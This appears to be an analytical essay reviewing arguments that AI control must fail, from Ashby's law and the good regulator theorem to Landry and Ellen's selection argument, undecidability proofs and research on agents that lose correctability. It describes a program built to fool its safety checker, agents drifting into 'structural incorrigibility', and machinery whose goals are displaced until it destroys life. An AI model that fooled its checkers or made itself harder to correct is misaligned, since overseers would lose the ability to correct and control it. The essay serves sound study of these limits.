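For example, suppose the weather can cool a room by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, which makes 8 possible disturbances. The heater has 4 settings, which add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. The best a controller can do is keep the room at its target or one degree below it. With 8 disturbances and only 4 responses, the controller must use at least one response for two different disturbances, and those two leave the room at different temperatures, so there are always at least 2 outcomes.

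*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. K is the variety that buffering removes without any action by the regulator, as thick walls do for a room. If we measure variety in powers of two, the heater example gives 3 − 2 − 0 = 1, which means 2 outcomes. Walls thick enough to halve the number of distinct disturbances would raise K to 1, and the controller could then hold a single temperature.

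*W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a page of notes on his work, calls the law of requisite variety a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" that some people mistake for a fact about the world. Both descriptions seem fair, because the law follows from its assumptions but those assumptions don't always hold. For example, a roof keeps out every pattern of raindrops with one response, so we can't tell how many responses a regulator needs by counting the ways the world can vary.

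To use the law against AI control, someone would have to show that the dangerous disturbances will always outnumber the available responses. This doesn't follow from the law, and a more capable system has more responses. The law also doesn't restrict what the target is. A thermostat with a lamp warming its sensor may have all the responses it needs to keep the sensor at 70°F while the room stays cold.

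### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a paper whose title states its theorem: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified version of the system. Some critics of AI control cite the theorem as a limit, because an AI could never contain a full model of a world more complex than itself.

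Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof doesn't establish what its title claims, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". A more complicated regulator could succeed without being a model. Researchers have also built many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

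Virgo and colleagues prove a different version. They consider an agent, its environment and a "good set" of acceptable states, such as those where a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay in the good set forever. An observer can consistently interpret any good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that the agent updates using its sensor readings.

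These beliefs can be trivial. If a heater is stuck on low, and low happens to be right for the room, an observer can credit it with a single, unchanging belief that low heat suits the room. Good regulation therefore doesn't require a detailed copy of the world, and the theorem gives little support to the claim that the world is too complex for an AI to control.

We also can't use the theorem to determine whether an agent has the intended goal. In Virgo and colleagues' account, the observer chooses the good set, and a different observer could choose another for the same machine. The theorem concerns what an observer can say about an agent that already has some target. Like Ashby's law, it doesn't explain where the target came from.

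### The argument of Landry and Ellen

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that failure is certain. Ellen's essay *The Control Problem*, which presents reasoning learned from Landry, is about machinery that no longer needs people. Such machinery would run its own mines, factories and power stations, make its own replacement parts, and keep learning. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the argument, the conclusion is that machinery of this kind could not, even in principle, coexist with living things.

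The argument involves two opposing feedback loops. In one, the machinery tries to control its own effects, which requires it to detect them, model what they will lead to, compare the result with its goals and correct any difference. In the other, parts of the machinery become more common if they happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as moth populations became darker in sooty cities.

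Will Petillo set out the reasoning in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, with Ellen checking the account and Petillo taking no position on whether it is true. In brief:

1. No system can sense, model and act on everything that matters in its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it didn't foresee.
3. Some of these effects will make parts of the machinery act in ways that favour their own growth.
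4. Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Growth-oriented parts and goals gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions. Chip factories, for example, use temperatures and chemicals that would kill people.
8. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
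9. The machinery therefore destroys all biological life in the end, whatever values its makers gave it.

The argument allows that the system might start out with exactly the intended goal, so it doesn't depend on a mistake in training. The first two steps are easy to accept, and selection does act wherever things copy themselves with variations. People on both sides of the discussion agree that the argument depends mainly on step 5. Without that step, the system might notice the growth-oriented parts and remove them.

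Petillo supports step 5 by comparing two kinds of prediction. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the movements of its atoms average out. The paths of three bodies orbiting one another are hard to predict for long, because tiny errors in the starting positions grow exponentially. If a superintelligence's effects on the world are more like those paths, it can't foresee them.

However, a system can often control what it can't predict far ahead. Suppose an error doubles every day, and each correction removes 90% of it. With daily corrections, an error of 1 grows to 2 and then falls to 0.2, so it shrinks every day. With weekly corrections, it grows to 128 and then falls only to 12.8, so it gets larger every week. Control depends on how fast the system can detect and correct errors, so the difficulty of long-range prediction doesn't by itself show that control will fail.

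Selection works in a similar way. Suppose one part in a million copies itself 5% faster than the rest. If nothing stops these parts, they will make up half the machinery after about 283 generations. If inspections remove 10% of them each generation, their numbers relative to the rest shrink by 5.5% per generation, because 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945.

Ellen has a good answer to this question. Inspections remove the harmful variants they can detect, so the ones that keep spreading will be those they miss. But this makes failure certain only if there will always be harmful variants that inspections can't catch, these variants keep their advantage, and nothing else limits their spread.

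### Could an aligned system prevent this?

A system that understood the argument might remove the conditions for selection. For instance, it could build every part from a protected master copy, so that no part affected how many copies of itself the factories made. Differences between parts could not then accumulate through selection.

One critic in the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough* also argues that a superintelligence could keep a safety margin by taking on less than it is capable of and using the spare resources for backups, so that small errors cancel out instead of building up. The critic points out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and expects control to be easier for a more intelligent system.

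Defenders of the argument accept that engineers can correct errors in stored data very reliably, and that backups work well in aircraft. But they point out that an aircraft's software isn't constantly changing, while this machinery would keep learning and rebuilding itself. They also argue that more intelligence requires more components, which can interact in many more ways. They cite the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier crashes.

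The Boeing example supports the claim that nobody can guarantee success, but not that failure is certain, since most aircraft never lose a panel and investigators could find out why this one did. A defender of the claim that failure is certain can reply that one failure would be enough if it killed everyone. That is a reason to demand a very low risk, but it doesn't show that a low risk is impossible.

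Another critic argues that if people can work out that an aligned superintelligence won't stay aligned, the superintelligence can work this out too, and will shut itself down if it shares their wishes. The critic compares it to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf. The villager loves his neighbours, so when he learns that he will kill them all at the next full moon, he kills himself first.

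A defender objects that the villager's love might not last long enough for him to act on it. A superintelligence might stop caring about people almost immediately, or it might decide that alignment was impossible and turn to its other goals. But Petillo's version of the argument allows for a system that starts out aligned and changes gradually under selection. Such a system would have time to shut itself down, which doesn't require control over every effect it has on the world. It could also decline to become self-sufficient. Neither option helps if the system fails to notice the danger, or if other systems go ahead anyway.

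Nobody has published a proof of step 5 that other researchers can check. Petillo treats the proof as outside the scope of the summary, and a reader who asked for a link to it was asked to be patient with a long and unfamiliar argument. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, says that Landry has formalised the reasoning in a mix of computer programs and precise analytical language, but that it has not been proved as a theorem in mathematical notation.

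The project planned to produce one with Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for work on the long-term future. Sandberg proposed a toy model that represents both the AI and its control system as functions that turn strings of bits into other bits. A function is "hashy" if it mixes its inputs so thoroughly that a small change can alter the output unpredictably. The aim was to find how complex and hashy the AI can be before no control system can keep its output within the desired range. *Limits to Control Workshop*, a 2025 reading list, still described Sandberg's paper on the limits of control as forthcoming.

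Even if someone proved this for the model, real AI systems might not be hashy enough for the proof to apply. People design most useful machines to be much more predictable than a hashy system. For now, step 5 is an assumption with some arguments in its favour, and the conclusion that failure is certain depends on it.

### No program can check every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour, unless every program has that property or none does. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) to argue that no procedure could always tell whether a superintelligence would harm people.

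Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the reasoning with a program built to fool its checker. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and correctly reports whether it is safe. A programmer can then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program does something harmful if the checker reports that it is safe, and does nothing if the checker reports that it is dangerous. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

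The checker can fail even when it can read the program's entire code, so this limit is different from the one on learning goals from behaviour, where two goals can fit the same evidence. But the proof shows only that every checker fails on some program. Many individual programs are easy to check, such as one that prints "hello" and stops.

Developers only have to certify the program they intend to use, not every possible program, and they can design it to be easier to certify. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from parts that always halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. If its input is 20 bits long, a computer can check all of the roughly one million possible inputs. This becomes infeasible as inputs get longer, since there are more possible 300-bit inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

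Their more practical suggestion is a filter. A second program judges each output, and if it rejects one, the system sends a harmless default reply instead. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge. The guarantee can fail when an agent runs the network repeatedly, because the loop might never end, and a series of individually acceptable outputs might combine into something the judge never evaluated. Developers can fix the first problem by limiting the number of steps.

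The harder problem is writing a judge that captures what people want. If the judge looks only at a thermometer, the filter guarantees a good reading, but the room may still be cold. The original paper states explicitly that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned, though the later journal version has the bold title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

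Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this escape is too narrow for a general intelligence. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of computation. No algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems. The paper also applies Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. If the rewriting can break a safety property, no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether the next version will preserve it.

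Gumbau Mezquita says this doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, but concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a certificate that it will stay safe. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a program prints a number and keeps rewriting itself, with each version printing a number one higher than the last. The safety rule is never to print 100. A program that prints 99 will break the rule after its next rewrite, and no algorithm can recognise every program that prints 99, so the theorem applies. But we can prove that a program that starts at 101 will never print 100, even though it never stops changing.

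Computability arguments therefore rest on a proven mathematical premise, that no checker works for every program, and on an assumption that a powerful AI must be the kind of program people can't check. The assumption may well be true of the huge neural networks that companies build today, which nobody designed to be verifiable. Gumbau Mezquita treats a restriction on how a system may rewrite itself as a sacrifice of generality. That could be a real drawback, but developers might choose to accept it.

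### Agents that stop responding to correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe how feedback could stop working on an agent that never resists it. An agent that can rewrite how it learns might behave well in every current test while gradually losing its capacity to learn from correction. They call this capacity "teachability" and its loss "structural incorrigibility".

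They describe three ways an agent could become harder to correct. It might discard concepts that don't help with its tasks, such as consent, and then be unable to represent a correction that depends on them. It might let people's corrections influence its learning less. Or it might start rejecting any change to itself that would make it easier to correct. In the second case, if the agent halved the weight it gave to corrections each time it rewrote itself, a correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect after ten rewrites. The agent would still be running its update procedure, so someone who checked only that the procedure was running would see nothing wrong.

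Their experiment is a very small test of this idea. They trained a simple classifier on artificial data and either stopped at a fixed limit or let training continue. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The researchers then gave both the same corrective training, which improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the version that had stopped and by 0.44 points in the other. That is about 12% less improvement, but the 0.06-point difference is much smaller than the margins on the two figures, which are both above 0.3 points.

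The classifier also didn't rewrite itself or choose to continue training. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy and don't present it as evidence about advanced systems. Earlier research on "loss of plasticity" provides better support. It found that neural networks can become worse at learning new things after long training, which shows that a system can keep its skills while becoming harder to teach. Their argument depends on the premise that agents pursuing their goals will tend to rewrite themselves in this direction, which remains a hypothesis.

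Wang and colleagues don't claim the problem is unsolvable. They propose that an agent should adopt a change to itself only if the change passes two tests, one of whether it helps with the task and one of whether the agent can still learn from correction. The agent must not be able to alter the tests. Developers could also give the agent a standard set of corrections at intervals and measure how much they change its behaviour in new situations.

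That would usefully add to ordinary testing, which measures what a system does now. It could still miss an agent that recognises the standard corrections and responds only to those. And a teachable agent will learn whatever its teachers reward, so their mistakes matter as much as before.

### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

Großmann (2026) combines several of these concerns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, claiming that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it, and that it wouldn't be enough to keep society safe.

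The first claim starts from the observation that people disagree about values and change their minds. AI systems can also influence those values, so if people correct an agent until it satisfies them, the agent may have changed what satisfies them. This is a serious difficulty for aligning an AI with human values in general. It matters much less for a narrow target, such as never disabling a security alert without permission, and Großmann accepts that developers can specify some narrow targets.

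For the second claim, Großmann cites proofs that checking even simple properties of neural networks can be extremely hard in the worst case, along with evidence that monitors miss things and that training can teach the wrong goal. Großmann acknowledges that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. "Not solvable" therefore means nobody has a general guarantee covering every situation where people might use a system, which is a much weaker claim than the title suggests.

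Großmann argues that such a guarantee matters because even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, much as a low rate of cheating does for someone who uses an agent all day. But we can't tell from the number of failures how harmful they will be. A thousand wrong train times would do little harm, while a single failure that let an AI escape human control could be disastrous.

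The third claim is the most relevant to feedback, because it concerns loops that no single system controls. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing by Danielle Ensign and colleagues. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 51 crimes in one and 49 in the other. The police send their only patrol wherever the records show more crime, and the patrol records one crime a day. After 100 days, the records show 151 crimes in the first district and still 49 in the second. Every new record is accurate, but the feedback has turned a small difference in the records into a large one because the police collect data only where they expect more crime.

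They could correct this by sometimes sending the patrol to the other district. The example shows that accurate feedback can mislead people when their decisions determine what they observe, but it doesn't show that they can never notice and fix the problem.

Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than single agents. In one, models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles met business goals better when they worked as an organisation, but followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann concedes that none of these experiments established that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with. The experiments support the premise that good behaviour in one agent doesn't ensure good behaviour in a group, but they don't show that groups must behave badly.

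Großmann recommends continuing to monitor how AI affects society, reassessing which uses need restricting, and making institutions better able to recover from harm. These are feedback loops too, and they would be pointless if failure were certain.
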